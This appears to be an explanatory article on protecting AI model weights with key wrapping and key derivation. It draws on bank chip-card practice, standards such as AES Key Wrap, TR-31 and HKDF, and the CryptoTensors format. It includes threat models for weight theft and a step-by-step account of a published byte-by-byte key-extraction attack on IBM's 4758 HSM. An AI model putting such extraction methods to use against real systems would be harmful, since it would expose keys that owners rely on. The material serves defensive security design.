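# Key wrapping and root-key derivation for protecting AI model weights

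## What it means to separate model weights from their key

Two standard methods of managing cryptographic keys are key wrapping, which encrypts one key under another, and root-key derivation, which computes many keys from a single secret. Banks use such methods to run millions of chip cards. An AI developer can use them to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system, by distributing encrypted copies and keeping control of the key that decrypts them.

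Whoever has the weights in readable form can run and copy the model. A RAND (2024) study of how to protect weights from theft cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, that a thief can also strip out the safety training.

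### A large ciphertext and a small key

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble data into ciphertext and to restore it. A modern key has 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which allows about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, too many for anyone to try. Frontier weights reach terabytes, according to RAND, and a 1-terabyte model is about 31 billion times the size of its key. The encrypted file can be stored almost anywhere as long as the key stays secret. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore allows encrypted weights to be kept in ordinary cloud storage, with less security than the place where they are decrypted.

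RAND considers the large size of frontier weights an advantage for defenders, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice and stop. A 32-byte key, however, is small enough to write on a slip of paper. Separating the weights from their key therefore improves security only if the key is much better protected than the weights would have been.

Encryption alone hides data but does not reveal tampering. Authenticated encryption adds a check value, computed with the key, so that decryption fails if anyone has altered the ciphertext. This protects weights against both sabotage and accidental corruption. AES-GCM, a common algorithm, accepts at most about 69 gigabytes per message, so a terabyte model must be split into at least fifteen pieces, and the software must also check that all of them are present and in order.

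The data key encrypts the weights, and a key-encryption key encrypts only other keys. The owner wraps the data key under a key-encryption key and stores it next to the encrypted weights. To give a new machine access, the owner re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key, not the terabyte of weights.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that performs operations with a key internally and returns only the results. A key service stores keys and controls who may use them, often using HSMs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that with a key service, an attacker needs authorization under the service's policy to decrypt a model, rather than knowledge of the key. This is safer in most respects, but it makes the policy worth attacking.

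### Why the weights must become readable

An HSM can hide a key for the key's whole life because the device does all the work that needs the key, and that work takes little computation. Running a model, by contrast, requires a processor to have the weights' actual values, because it answers a prompt by multiplying the prompt's numerical form by the weights, layer after layer.

Homomorphic encryption is the known way around the problem. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not mature enough for AI inference (running a trained model) at the necessary scale and speed, and that inference therefore requires full decryption. Measurements from 2026 bear them out, although the times are falling fast. All of the following concern Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

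- Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, took 366.4 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens on one NVIDIA H100, a data-center AI chip.
- You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, brought a prompt of the same length down to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.
- *Cachemir* (2026) gives 1.61 minutes for generating a single token.

Without encryption, one such chip does either job in a small fraction of a second. The largest models are far bigger, with hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. If the time grew in proportion to size, a trillion-parameter model would need more than three hours per token at *Cachemir*'s speed. This estimate is rough, but the model would still be too slow to use after any plausible correction.

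Another obstacle besides speed is that this research mostly aims to hide the customer's prompt from the company running the model. In the system of Fan and colleagues, the server holds the weights in plaintext, and the threat model explicitly leaves them unprotected. Hiding the weights too would require multiplying ciphertext by ciphertext, which has substantially higher overhead, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). In the basic schemes, a result computed from weights encrypted under the owner's key is also encrypted under that key, so the customer would have to send every answer back to the owner for decryption.

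Mixed designs, in which the customer's computer does part of the work, create another way for the weights to leak. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that one encrypted example took 1.86 hours and describes the model's confidentiality as "operational rather than cryptographic". A determined client could recover the weights piece by piece with ordinary regression.

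Readable weights must therefore exist at every endpoint, which is any machine or cluster that runs a copy of the model. They are usually kept in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor whose memory should stay unreadable even to the machine's owner and operating system. The hardware also disables debugging tools inside that region. Some AI chips, including the H100, offer this protection themselves, so it covers the processor that performs the model's multiplications.

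A TEE is of little use to a remote model owner who cannot verify that it is running. Attestation provides this verification. The hardware signs a statement identifying the chip and the code it is running, and the key service checks the statement before releasing a key. However, Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, points out that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a genuine chip or from an attacker who has extracted the signing key from one.

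### The three parties

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an inference computation, each of which wants protection without having to trust the other two.

| Party | What it brings | What it must not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The weights and architecture | The customer's prompts and the model's answers |
| Infrastructure operator | Machines, storage and their upkeep | The weights, the prompts and the answers |
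| Customer | The prompts | The weights and architecture |

All three appear in a recent commercial launch. Since December 2, 2026, customers have been able to run Claude models inside their own data centers, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). The customer supplies the building, power and network connection, Amazon's cloud division AWS installs and operates the system, and the model is Anthropic's (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). The Turkish bank Akbank is an early user. AWS also offers OpenAI models on the same terms, according to its product page, *AI Factories*, which describes hardware designed to prevent anyone, including AWS, from accessing the customer's workloads.

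In other deployments the customer is also the operator. In a reference architecture for this case from the chip maker NVIDIA, the model arrives at the customer's site fully encrypted, and a key-release service unlocks it only after attestation. The model provider keeps exclusive control of the weights, while the customer controls what goes in, where the answers go and what the system may log. The standard Pogorelec describes, OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, has the same purpose. Its public demonstration runs on synthetic evidence, so a pass confirms the protocol's logic but does not test the hardware. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, one of the standard's proponents writes that it is reasonable for the customer to want to run the machines and for the provider to want only an approved application to be able to use the weights.

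This case is harder for the model owner because the party that must not learn the weights has the machine in its own building and can work on it for as long as it likes. A bank is in much the same position with a payment card in a customer's wallet.

### What RAND's security levels measure

The protection that model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. The levels apply to all of a developer's defenses, including staff and buildings, so an encryption scheme alone does not have a level. RAND lists measures for each level, some of which directly concern weights and keys.

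| Level | Attacker the system should thwart | Examples of measures for weights and keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | All keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central, restricted storage; interfaces that hinder copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | TEEs for weights in use; hardware limits on output rate |
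| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated storage network; no alternative way to recover keys |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and recommended developing devices like HSMs with an interface suited to machine learning. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but that estimate is now a year and a half old.

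Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, as requiring the key for the weights to originate in the TEE and stay there. Under that reading, a developer who keeps the key in an ordinary cloud key service can satisfy SL2's rule on keys but still fall short of SL4.

### The bank's method and a model with 1,000 endpoints

A bank that issues chip cards keeps a master key in an HSM. For each new card, the HSM uses a one-way function to compute a card key from the master key and the card's account number, so nobody can work back from the card key to the master key. The bank loads the card key into the chip and doesn't need to keep a list of issued keys, because the HSM can recompute each one from the account number. When the cardholder pays, the chip uses its key to compute a short code over the transaction details, and the HSM recomputes the key to check the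 code. A thief who extracts the key from one chip can imitate only that card, and only until the bank blocks it, but a thief who obtains the master key can imitate every card.

For example, a 1-terabyte model might run at 1,000 endpoints for 50 customers. The owner encrypts the weights once, under one data key, and distributes 1,000 identical ciphertexts, a petabyte in all. Each endpoint has its own key-encryption key, which the owner derives from a root key and the endpoint's identifier, much as the bank derives a card key. The owner wraps the data key under each endpoint's key, and the 1,000 wrapped copies total about 40 kilobytes. In this example the root key is also the weight-release key, the key that unlocks the weights everywhere.

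On paper the two hierarchies look alike. But each card key vouches for one account, whereas all 1,000 endpoint keys open the same model.

### Four thefts

An attacker can go after this system in four places. (Copying a model's behavior by sending it large numbers of questions is another danger, which RAND lists separately; encrypting the weights does nothing against it.)

1. The ciphertext. The thief copies the encrypted terabyte from storage or in transit. Without the data key it is useless, but it does not expire. If the data key leaks years later, the stolen copy opens, even if the owner has long since re-encrypted every copy still in service.

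2. An endpoint's key. The thief extracts one of the 1,000 key-encryption keys and uses it to unwrap the data key. The thief also needs a ciphertext, and any of the 1,000 will do. Since the design deliberately leaves ciphertexts in less protected storage, the owner should assume that a capable attacker already has one.

3. The readable weights at an endpoint. The thief takes them from memory while the model is running, or through a flaw in the program that loads them. This theft requires no key, and no later change of keys undoes it. Bulk is the remaining defense: a terabyte takes over two hours to leave through a connection of 1 gigabit per second, and more than nine days at 10 megabits. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether limits on output rate are worth their cost to legitimate use.

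4. The root key. With it the thief can derive the key of every endpoint, including endpoints that the owner has yet to set up. An attacker may not even have to copy it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over the administrator's account at the model owner's cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key service's policy to grant himself access and has the service decrypt them. The key never leaves the service.

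## Key wrapping: encrypting one key under another

Key wrapping protects an existing key, such as the data key for a model's weights, while it is stored or sent over a network. Only someone with the right key-encryption key can recover the key or produce another wrapped key that the recipient will accept.

*Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2012), the US government's guidance on key wrapping, defines a key-wrap algorithm as deterministic authenticated encryption for keys. Deterministic means the same inputs always give the same output. AES-GCM and similar algorithms for general data need a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. If it repeats, an attacker can learn about the messages and forge new ones. A key-wrap algorithm avoids this danger because it needs no nonce. The guidance also allows AES-GCM for encrypting keys, so "wrapping" can mean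 either the task or the algorithms designed specifically for it.

Key derivation cannot replace wrapping, because the owner cannot choose the key it produces. Deriving a key for each of 1,000 endpoints gives 1,000 different keys, but the endpoints hold identical ciphertexts and need the same data key to decrypt them. With wrapping, the owner can choose one data key and encrypt it separately under each endpoint's key.

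Public-key transport encrypts a key under the recipient's public key, so the two parties need no shared secret beforehand. Because anyone can encrypt under a public key, the recipient needs separate proof of who sent the key, such as a digital signature.

### AES Key Wrap, step by step

AES is a block cipher that, under a given key, turns each 128-bit block into another 128-bit block. A 256-bit data key spans two blocks. Encrypting them separately would let an attacker combine halves from different wrapped keys, and the recipient could not detect the change.

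The US standards agency NIST posted a solution in 2001, and Schaad and Housley (2002), in *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Key Wrap Algorithm*, made it available as an internet specification. For a 256-bit data key it works as follows:

1. Split the data key into four 64-bit blocks, R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>4</sub>. Set a fifth 64-bit value, A, to a fixed constant, which is A6A6A6A6A6A6A6A6 in hexadecimal.
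2. Join A and R<sub>1</sub> into one 128-bit block and encrypt it with AES under the key-encryption key.
3. Replace R<sub>1</sub> with the right half of the result. Combine the left half with the step number t by exclusive-or, which flips each bit where t has a 1, and make that the new A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with R<sub>2</sub>, R<sub>3</sub> and R<sub>4</sub> to complete one pass.
5. Make six passes in total, so that t counts from 1 to 24.
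6. Output A followed by R<sub>1</sub> to R<sub>4</sub>. These five blocks make 40 bytes.

If K is the key-encryption key, each step computes

B = AES(K, A | R<sub>i</sub>), then A = left half of B ⊕ t, and R<sub>i</sub> = right half of B.

After one pass, R<sub>1</sub> depends only on the first quarter of the data key, but by the end of the sixth pass, every bit of the output depends on every bit of the data key.

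Unwrapping runs the 24 steps backwards with AES decryption and then compares A with the constant. If they match, the algorithm returns the data key. Otherwise it must return an error and no key material. Changing even one of the 320 bits, or using the wrong key-encryption key, scrambles A, and a random string passes the check with probability 1 in 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 1 in 18 quintillion. Since repeated guesses improve an attacker's odds, Dworkin advises monitoring failed attempts and, if necessary, limiting them.

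This thorough mixing is slow because it uses twelve AES operations for every 128 bits of input, compared with roughly one for the encryption in AES-GCM. The difference is negligible for a data key. NIST's length limit of about 144 petabytes would allow an owner to wrap a terabyte of weights directly, but this would take some 750 billion AES operations. Each operation needs the result of the one before, so extra processors would not help, and an endpoint could not read any of the weights until it had unwrapped all of them. It makes more sense to encrypt the weights with a faster algorithm and wrap only the 32-byte key.

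### A definition of secure wrapping

Standards bodies discussed key wrapping for years without a precise statement of what it should achieve. Rogaway and Shrimpton (2007), in *Deterministic Authenticated-Encryption*, supplied one. Their definition has the form of a game, in which an attacker can send queries to an encryption service and a decryption service but cannot see inside them. The attacker faces one of two situations:

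- Real: the services encrypt and decrypt under a random secret key.
- Fake: the encryption service returns random bits of the right length, and the decryption service rejects everything.

The attacker must work out which situation it is. The scheme's weakness against a particular attacker is

advantage = Pr[attacker says "real" when it is real] − Pr[attacker says "real" when it is fake].

The rules exclude trivial wins, such as asking for the decryption of something the encryption service produced. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage. This definition covers secrecy, because real ciphertexts must look like random bits. It also covers authenticity, because an attacker who forged a single valid ciphertext would win when the real decryption service accepted it.

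A deterministic scheme reveals whether two ciphertexts made under the same key contain the same plaintext. For ordinary messages this can be serious, since an eavesdropper might recognize a repeated "yes". Random 256-bit keys practically never coincide, and Rogaway and Shrimpton proved that this randomness makes up for the missing nonce. In the example with 1,000 endpoints, the wrapped copies all look different because each endpoint has its own key-encryption key. But if the owner sends one endpoint the same 40 bytes again after an update, an observer learns that the data key has not changed.

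AES Key Wrap was published without a proof that it meets this definition. Rogaway and Shrimpton expected that it does and found no attack, but they criticized the amount of computation it needs and some unexplained design choices. Their own scheme, SIV, computes a check value over the key and any accompanying information, and uses that value as the starting point for ordinary encryption of the key. The recipient decrypts the key, recomputes the check value and compares it with the one received. Rogaway and Shrimpton proved that an attacker's advantage against SIV is at most the sum of the advantages against its two components plus q/2<sup>n</sup>, where q is the number of queries and n is the length of the check value in bits. With AES, n is 128, so a million queries add about 3 × 10<sup>−33</sup>.

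The lack of a proof is a minor concern for model weights, since a thief would have much easier options than breaking AES Key Wrap. Another problem raised in the paper matters more in practice, which is that a wrapped key should carry authenticated information about its permitted use and expiry date, but plain AES Key Wrap has no efficient way to include it.

### Key blocks: binding a key to its permitted use

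The same 32-byte key could encrypt data, wrap other keys or compute check values, so banks' HSMs attach attributes to each key that limit its use. According to IBM's *TR-31 symmetric key management*, different manufacturers recorded these attributes in incompatible ways. Banks that exchanged keys between systems therefore usually sent the encrypted key without its attributes, and the receiving side attached new ones.

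An insider at the receiving end could therefore relabel a key-encryption key as a key for decrypting data. The HSM would then treat the wrapped keys as ordinary data, decrypt them and output the keys in plaintext.

A key block prevents this by binding the attributes to the key cryptographically. The US financial industry's standards committee published the TR-31 format in 2005, as a technical report rather than a binding standard. Its successor, ANSI X9.143, followed in 2021, with corrections in 2022. The block starts with a readable 16-character header, which includes these fields:

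| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Usage | D0 for encrypting data, K0 for wrapping keys |
| Algorithm | AES |
| Mode of use | E for encrypting only, D for decrypting only, B for both |
| Exportability | Whether the key may leave the device |

An HSM maps these codes to the operations it will perform. In the mapping that the manufacturer Thales documents, a D0 key with mode D can decrypt data but not encrypt it, and a K0 key can only wrap or unwrap.

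In the current AES method, the device derives two separate keys from the key-encryption key. It uses one to compute a check value over the header and the secret key, and the other to encrypt the secret key, with the check value as the starting point. This design is very close to SIV. If an attacker changes K0 to D0 in the header, the check value no longer matches and the receiving device rejects the block. Kisley (2022), in *X9.143 and PCI PIN Compliant Key Blocks*, explains why the two keys come from a one-way function. Older methods formed them by combining the key-encryption key with known constants, so anyone who recovered either key could work back to the key-encryption key.

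The card industry has since made such binding compulsory for the keys that protect PINs. The original deadline was January 2018, according to a notice on PCI SSC's *revisions to the implementation date for PCI PIN Security Requirement 18-3* (2017), but this proved too early. The council then introduced the rule in three phases. SECURITM's *PIN Security Requirements* lists January 1, 2025 as the effective date of the last phase, which covers merchants' systems, payment terminals and cash machines.

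The weights' data key could travel in a block labeled for decryption only. An HSM could enforce that label by doing the decryption itself, but an endpoint has a terabyte to decrypt and would normally do it in the TEE, where software holds the data key in readable form. The label would then restrict the key's use only if that software enforced it. Kisley, an HSM engineer at IBM, tells buyers of banking equipment to ask a similar question about whether a device enforces the attributes or only reads and writes the format.

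### Wrapping the weights: CryptoTensors

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies key wrapping to model files. Its format extends Safetensors, a widely used one that consists of a readable header and the weights, divided into tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as one of the matrices in a layer. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has 707 tensors.

The software encrypts each tensor with AES-GCM under its own random data key. It wraps all the data keys under one master key, the key-encryption key, and stores the wrapped keys in the header. The header also contains the conditions for releasing the master key, in a policy language that software can evaluate. A digital signature protects the whole header, including each tensor's position and check value, so nobody can reorder or replace the encrypted tensors unnoticed.

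Loading a model takes five steps:

1. The loading software checks the header's signature.
2. It checks the policy's local conditions, which may concern the device's identity or an attestation report.
3. It sends the header and its evidence to the key service, which checks the signature again and evaluates the conditions for release.
4. If they hold, the service returns the master key.
5. The software unwraps a tensor's data key when the program first needs that tensor, decrypts the tensor and keeps the readable version in memory.

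The header also gives the location of the key used to check its signature. A key service should therefore accept only signers approved in advance. Otherwise an attacker could write a more permissive policy, sign it with a new key and point the service to that key.

The storage overhead is tiny, at about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor, or 178 kilobytes in total for Qwen3-32B. But loading became much slower. In vLLM, a common program for running models, the loading time for Qwen3-32B rose from 7.6 to 111.9 seconds. Across six models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, loading in vLLM took 6 to 20 times as long. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, it took 2 to 6 times as long. Once the weights were in memory, the models ran at practically the same speed as before.

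Cryptography accounts for little of this delay. When the researchers timed the loading of one tensor of about 300 megabytes, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds. Nearly all the rest went into copying data and converting it for Python. At those rates, a terabyte would take over twenty minutes to load in the prototype, including about three minutes of decryption. Better software should remove most of the time not spent on decryption, so loading time is not a strong argument against encrypting weights.

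Zhu and colleagues also suggest encrypting only the most sensitive tensors. Encrypting a tenth of Qwen3-8B's tensors made saving the file take only about 5% longer. They did not test whether an attacker could repair or retrain the encrypted tenth, so this option is hard to recommend for a valuable model.

Separate data keys do not limit the damage from a theft here, because the service releases the master key, which can unwrap the data keys for all 707 tensors. They do let a program decrypt only the tensors it needs. It would be safer to keep the master key in an HSM, unwrap the data keys there and return only the data keys. A malicious endpoint could still decrypt that model, but not other models whose data keys the owner had wrapped under the same master key.

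The threat model assumes that the attacker has the complete file and that the key service is trustworthy. It explicitly excludes the protection of that service and of the key distribution system. It also does not cover an attacker who can read the decrypted tensors in memory. The design is sound within those limits, but it leaves the harder part of the problem to the owner.

### What re-wrapping costs and what it cannot undo

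In the example with 1,000 endpoints, the owner can replace every key-encryption key by unwrapping the data key once and wrapping it 1,000 times. This takes about 24,000 AES operations, which an ordinary processor can do in a fraction of a second, and produces 40 kilobytes of wrapped keys. With CryptoTensors files, the owner would have to replace the wrapped keys in each header, but the extra data in 1,000 headers, at 178 kilobytes each, totals only 178 megabytes.

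To replace the data key, the owner must encrypt the terabyte again and replace all 1,000 copies. That means writing a petabyte, 25 billion times as much data as re-wrapping writes. Sending a petabyte over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes about 22 hours. The endpoints could avoid the transfer by re-encrypting their own copies, but they would still have to write a petabyte in total.

Re-wrapping is therefore the obvious choice for routine changes, such as adding an endpoint, moving one to new hardware or retiring an old key-encryption key on schedule. It does not stop someone who already has the data key from decrypting the weights, because they are still encrypted under that key.

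Rewrapping the data key may not help after the theft of a key-encryption key. Dworkin warns that disclosing such a key potentially compromises every key that it protects. The thief also needs the old 40-byte wrapped key, which is in the same storage as the encrypted weights. A thief who copied it before the owner replaced it can still recover the data key, so it is safest to assume that the data key has leaked too.

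Re-encrypting the petabyte under a new data key protects the weights only if the thief has the old key but no ciphertext yet, and only if the owner also destroys every old copy, including backups. A new data key is still worthwhile for the next version of the model, since the thief has never had those weights.

### Stealing a wrapped key with permitted commands

The HSM that unwraps a key also accepts commands from outside, and these can be a weakness even if the encryption is perfect. *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA* (Adida, Bond and colleagues, 2005) demonstrated this with the 4758, an HSM that IBM sold to banks. The device held a master key internally, and the bank stored its other keys outside it, each wrapped under a combination of the master key and a label for the key's type. Operators were never supposed to see any of these keys in readable form.

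IBM had added a command for sending a new key to a chip card. The operator supplied four things:

- a template for the message, up to 4,096 bytes long
- an offset, meaning the position in the template where the new key should go
- the new key, K1, in wrapped form
- the key shared with the card, K2, also in wrapped form

The device unwrapped both keys, inserted K1 into the template at the offset, encrypted the message under K2 and returned the result.

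The operator could abuse this to encrypt any text under K2 by writing the text into the template, adding a spare block at the end and having the device put K1 there. The operator could then cut off the last block of the ciphertext, which in the 4758's encryption modes left a valid encryption of everything before it.

To extract K1, the attacker first builds a dictionary of ciphertexts by encrypting 256 blocks, each with seven zero bytes followed by a different eighth byte. The attacker then submits a template of zeros with an offset of 7, so that the first block contains seven zeros and the first byte of K1. The dictionary entry that matches the resulting ciphertext reveals that byte. Next, the attacker uses an offset of 6, so that the first block contains six zeros, the byte just found and the unknown second byte, and builds a new dictionary to find it. The attacker repeats this for the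 rest of the key.

Adida, Bond and colleagues, in *Phish and Chips*, counted 257 queries per byte for the extraction, or 2,056 for a key of the old DES cipher. A brute-force search would have to try up to 2<sup>56</sup> keys, about 72 quadrillion. A similar command for sending PINs had the same flaw. The researchers worked from IBM's documentation, which did not rule out offsets that are not multiples of eight. The extraction works only if the device accepts such offsets.

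The attacker is a programmer at the bank who is allowed to use the command. Key blocks would not have stopped the attack, because the device was already enforcing its labels, which marked K1 as exportable and K2 as a key for messages to cards. The researchers blamed the command's generality. IBM had apparently wanted to support every card manufacturer's message format, so it let the operator choose where in the message the secret would go.

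A key service for model weights needs at least one dangerous command. To add an endpoint, it must rewrap the data key under the new endpoint's key-encryption key. If an attacker can get the service to accept a key-encryption key that the attacker knows, a single call to this command reveals the data key. The service should therefore generate the endpoints' keys itself or verify the hardware that holds them, and never accept a destination key merely because the caller supplied it.

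## Deriving many keys from one root key

A key service that creates the endpoints' key-encryption keys must either store them all or be able to compute them again. Key diversification lets it compute them. The service keeps one root key and obtains the key for endpoint i as

K<sub>i</sub> = F(root, identifier<sub>i</sub>),

where F is a pseudorandom function and the identifier is a serial number, an account number or another name that no other endpoint shares.

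### What a pseudorandom function guarantees

The definition resembles the one for secure key wrapping. An attacker submits identifiers and receives either the outputs of F under a secret random root key or random strings. F is pseudorandom if no attacker with realistic computing power can tell the difference. Two guarantees follow:

- Derived keys do not reveal the root key. An attacker who worked out the root key could compute one more output, compare it with the answer received and so recognize F.
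- Derived keys do not reveal each other. Random strings give no clue to one another, so an attacker who could predict one key from others would also have recognized F.

Daemen's *Management of Secret Keys* states both properties for the payment terminals of the Belgian company Banksys. They hold for any number of stolen keys, so a thief who has stolen the keys from 999 terminals still cannot compute the key of the thousandth.

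A function F can be hard to reverse and still fail to provide the second guarantee. Suppose F applied a one-way function to the root key and then combined the result with the identifier by exclusive-or. A thief with one derived key could undo the exclusive-or and compute every other key without learning the root key. Some card schemes have used an even weaker method. IBM's *DK AES PIN Part 4 Support* (2015), a manual for programmers of bank systems, includes one that combines data directly with the original key by exclusive-or. Anyone who knows the data and the resulting key can recover the original key.

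The guarantees also require a random root key. If an administrator made it from a six-digit code, a thief with one derived key could find the root key by trying all million codes. The identifiers can be public, but two endpoints with the same identifier would get the same key.

### Why banks compute keys instead of storing them

Banks now recompute card keys mainly to avoid managing a table of them, rather than to save storage space. A table with three 16-byte keys for each of 100 million cards would take only about 5 gigabytes, but the bank would have to keep it secret, back it up and update it at every site that approves payments. With derivation, the HSM at each site needs only the master keys.

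*EMV Key Management*, a paper by the banking software supplier Cryptomathic, describes one system that issues cards and another that approves payments. The two systems never have to send each other card keys, but both need the master key, so the bank has to protect it in two places.

Banks often have a separate company load the keys onto their smart cards. The patent *Personalization of smart cards* proposes that the bank derive the card keys in advance and send the company only those keys. The master keys then never leave the bank, so a thief at the company can steal only the card keys stored there. A model owner could likewise send a data center only the derived keys for that data center's endpoints and keep the root key elsewhere.

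### The EMV chain: bank, card, transaction

EMV is the international standard for chip cards, named after its founders Europay, MasterCard and Visa. *EMV in a nutshell* (van den Breekel, Ortiz-Yepes and colleagues, 2016) describes a key hierarchy in which the bank derives a card key from its issuer master key, and the card and the bank then derive a session key for each transaction.

The most common method for the card key works as follows:

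1. Write down the account number followed by the two-digit sequence number, which distinguishes cards with the same account number.
2. Keep the last 16 digits and pack them into 8 bytes, Y.
3. Encrypt Y under the issuer master key with Triple DES, which applies the old DES cipher three times.
4. Flip every bit of Y and encrypt the result in the same way.
5. Join the two results to form a 16-byte card key, and adjust one bit in each byte to meet a DES formatting rule.

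As a formula,

K<sub>card</sub> = 3DES(K<sub>issuer</sub>, Y) | 3DES(K<sub>issuer</sub>, Y ⊕ FF…FF).

EFTlab's *Cryptographic Calculator* gives an example with the account number 43219876543210987 and the sequence number 00. Y is then 1987654321098700, and under a test master key the card key begins C8B50713. The first three digits of the account number don't affect the result. This rarely matters, because the leading digits identify the bank and are the same on many of its cards. Demski's *MKDMethod* summarizes the specification's variant for account numbers longer than 16 digits. This variant hashes the number first, so every digit affects the key.

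The session key depends on the transaction counter, a 2-byte number that the card increases each time. In EMV's common method,

K<sub>session</sub> = 3DES(K<sub>card</sub>, counter | F0 | 00…00) | 3DES(K<sub>card</sub>, counter | 0F | 00…00).

The card computes its payment code with this key and sends the counter with the code, so the bank's HSM can derive the same session key. The counter has 65,536 possible values, so a card can have at most that many session keys of each type. A thief who learns one session key can forge codes only for that counter value.

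Banks also use different master keys for different purposes. IBM's *Derive ICC MK (CSNBDCM and CSNEDCM)* describes a service that can produce four keys for one card: one for payment codes, two for authenticating and encrypting the bank's updates to the card, and one for other data. Because the keys are separate, a mistake in handling updates does not necessarily expose the payment key.

German banks add a level at the top. The HSM uses AES to derive an issuer master key for each bank from the banking association's master key, then a card key and finally a session key. It labels the association's key as level 2, the issuer key as level 1 and the card key as level 0. Each derivation lowers the level by one, and only a level-0 key can produce a session key. The labels also restrict what the session key can be used for, so a programmer cannot skip a level or turn a key for check codes into a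 key for decryption. A model owner's HSM should enforce similar rules.

EMV's choice of cipher is a poor model for a new system, because an endpoint for a large model does not have a payment card's limits on computing power. Van den Breekel and colleagues attribute the standard's continued reliance on shared symmetric keys to the cost of public-key chips when it was designed. *Post Quantum PCI Use Cases* (2025), from the financial industry's cybersecurity association, FS-ISAC, still describes Triple DES as typical for the keys that protect card data during production.

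### HKDF and SP 800-108

Two modern standards offer better functions. HKDF, which Krawczyk and Eronen (2010), in *Extract-and-Expand HKDF*, specified for internet protocols, uses HMAC, a way of computing a check value from a key and a message with a hash function. It has two steps:

1. Extract: compute an intermediate key, P = HMAC(salt, input), where the salt is an optional random value that need not be secret.
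2. Expand: compute T<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(P, info | 1), where "info" says what the key is for. If the caller needs more output, continue with T<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(P, T<sub>1</sub> | info | 2), and so on.

The extract step is for secrets that are hard to guess but not uniformly random, such as the number that two computers agree on in a public-key exchange. A root key from an HSM's random number generator does not need this step.

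SP 800-108, the usual name for NIST's *Key Derivation Using Pseudorandom Functions* (2022), starts from a key that is already strong. Its simplest method, counter mode, computes

K = PRF(root, 1 | label | 0 | context | length).

The label describes the key's purpose, the context identifies the parties or devices, and the length is the number of bits requested. For longer keys, the pseudorandom function (PRF) runs again with the counter at 2, 3 and so on. The PRF can be HMAC, CMAC (which uses a block cipher such as AES) or KMAC (which uses the newer hash function Keccak). With HMAC and the common hash function SHA-256, one call gives a 256-bit key.

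HKDF and SP 800-108 treat output length differently. If a program uses HKDF to derive 16 bytes and later 32 bytes with the same info field, the first 16 bytes of both outputs are identical. SP 800-108 includes the length in the input, so the two outputs look unrelated. A designer who uses HKDF should therefore include the length or the algorithm in the info field.

NIST's 2022 revision also discusses key control (NIST, 2022). With CMAC, someone who already knows the root key and can choose part of the context may be able to make the function produce a particular key. This is a problem when two parties are supposed to have equal influence over a key, but it hardly matters for weights, because anyone who knows the root key can already compute every endpoint's key.

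Either standard is strong enough to protect weights. Counter mode suits a root key inside an HSM, and some hardware already supports it. NVIDIA's *NIST 800-108 Key Definition Functions* documents a version for Jetson, its family of small computers for robots and other devices. In this version, the program names a hardware key slot and supplies a label and a context.

### Keys that change over time

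A thief who extracts a card's key can compute the session key for every past transaction, because the counters are not secret. This would be serious for payment terminals, because they encrypt customers' PINs and an attacker might record the traffic for months before stealing a terminal.

Daemen's Dynamic Key Handling protects past keys by deleting each key after use. In the simplest version, a chain, the terminal uses a key once, replaces it with K<sub>t+1</sub> = F(K<sub>t</sub>) and erases the old one. F is one-way, so an attacker who captures a terminal cannot recover its past keys. But the HSM must either store the latest key of every terminal or start from the terminal's first key and repeat every step, which takes 999,999 steps to reach the millionth key.

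A tree shortens the path. From each key the terminal derives two others, so 15 keys form four levels:

1. The terminal uses key 0, derives keys 1 and 2 from it, and deletes it.
2. It uses key 1, derives keys 3 and 4, and deletes key 1.
3. It uses key 3, derives keys 7 and 8, and deletes key 3. It now stores keys 2, 4, 7 and 8.
4. It uses keys 7 and 8, which have no descendants, and then continues with key 4.

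A thief who opens the terminal after step 3 can compute every key the terminal has not yet used, but not keys 0, 1 and 3. The order also saves memory, because the terminal never stores more than four keys. Using the 15 keys in numerical order would require space for eight.

With about a million keys, the HSM needs at most 19 steps to reach any of them, and about 18 on average. (Daemen gives an average of less than 16, which appears to be a slip, since half the keys in such a tree are at the deepest level.) The terminal needs space for 20 keys.

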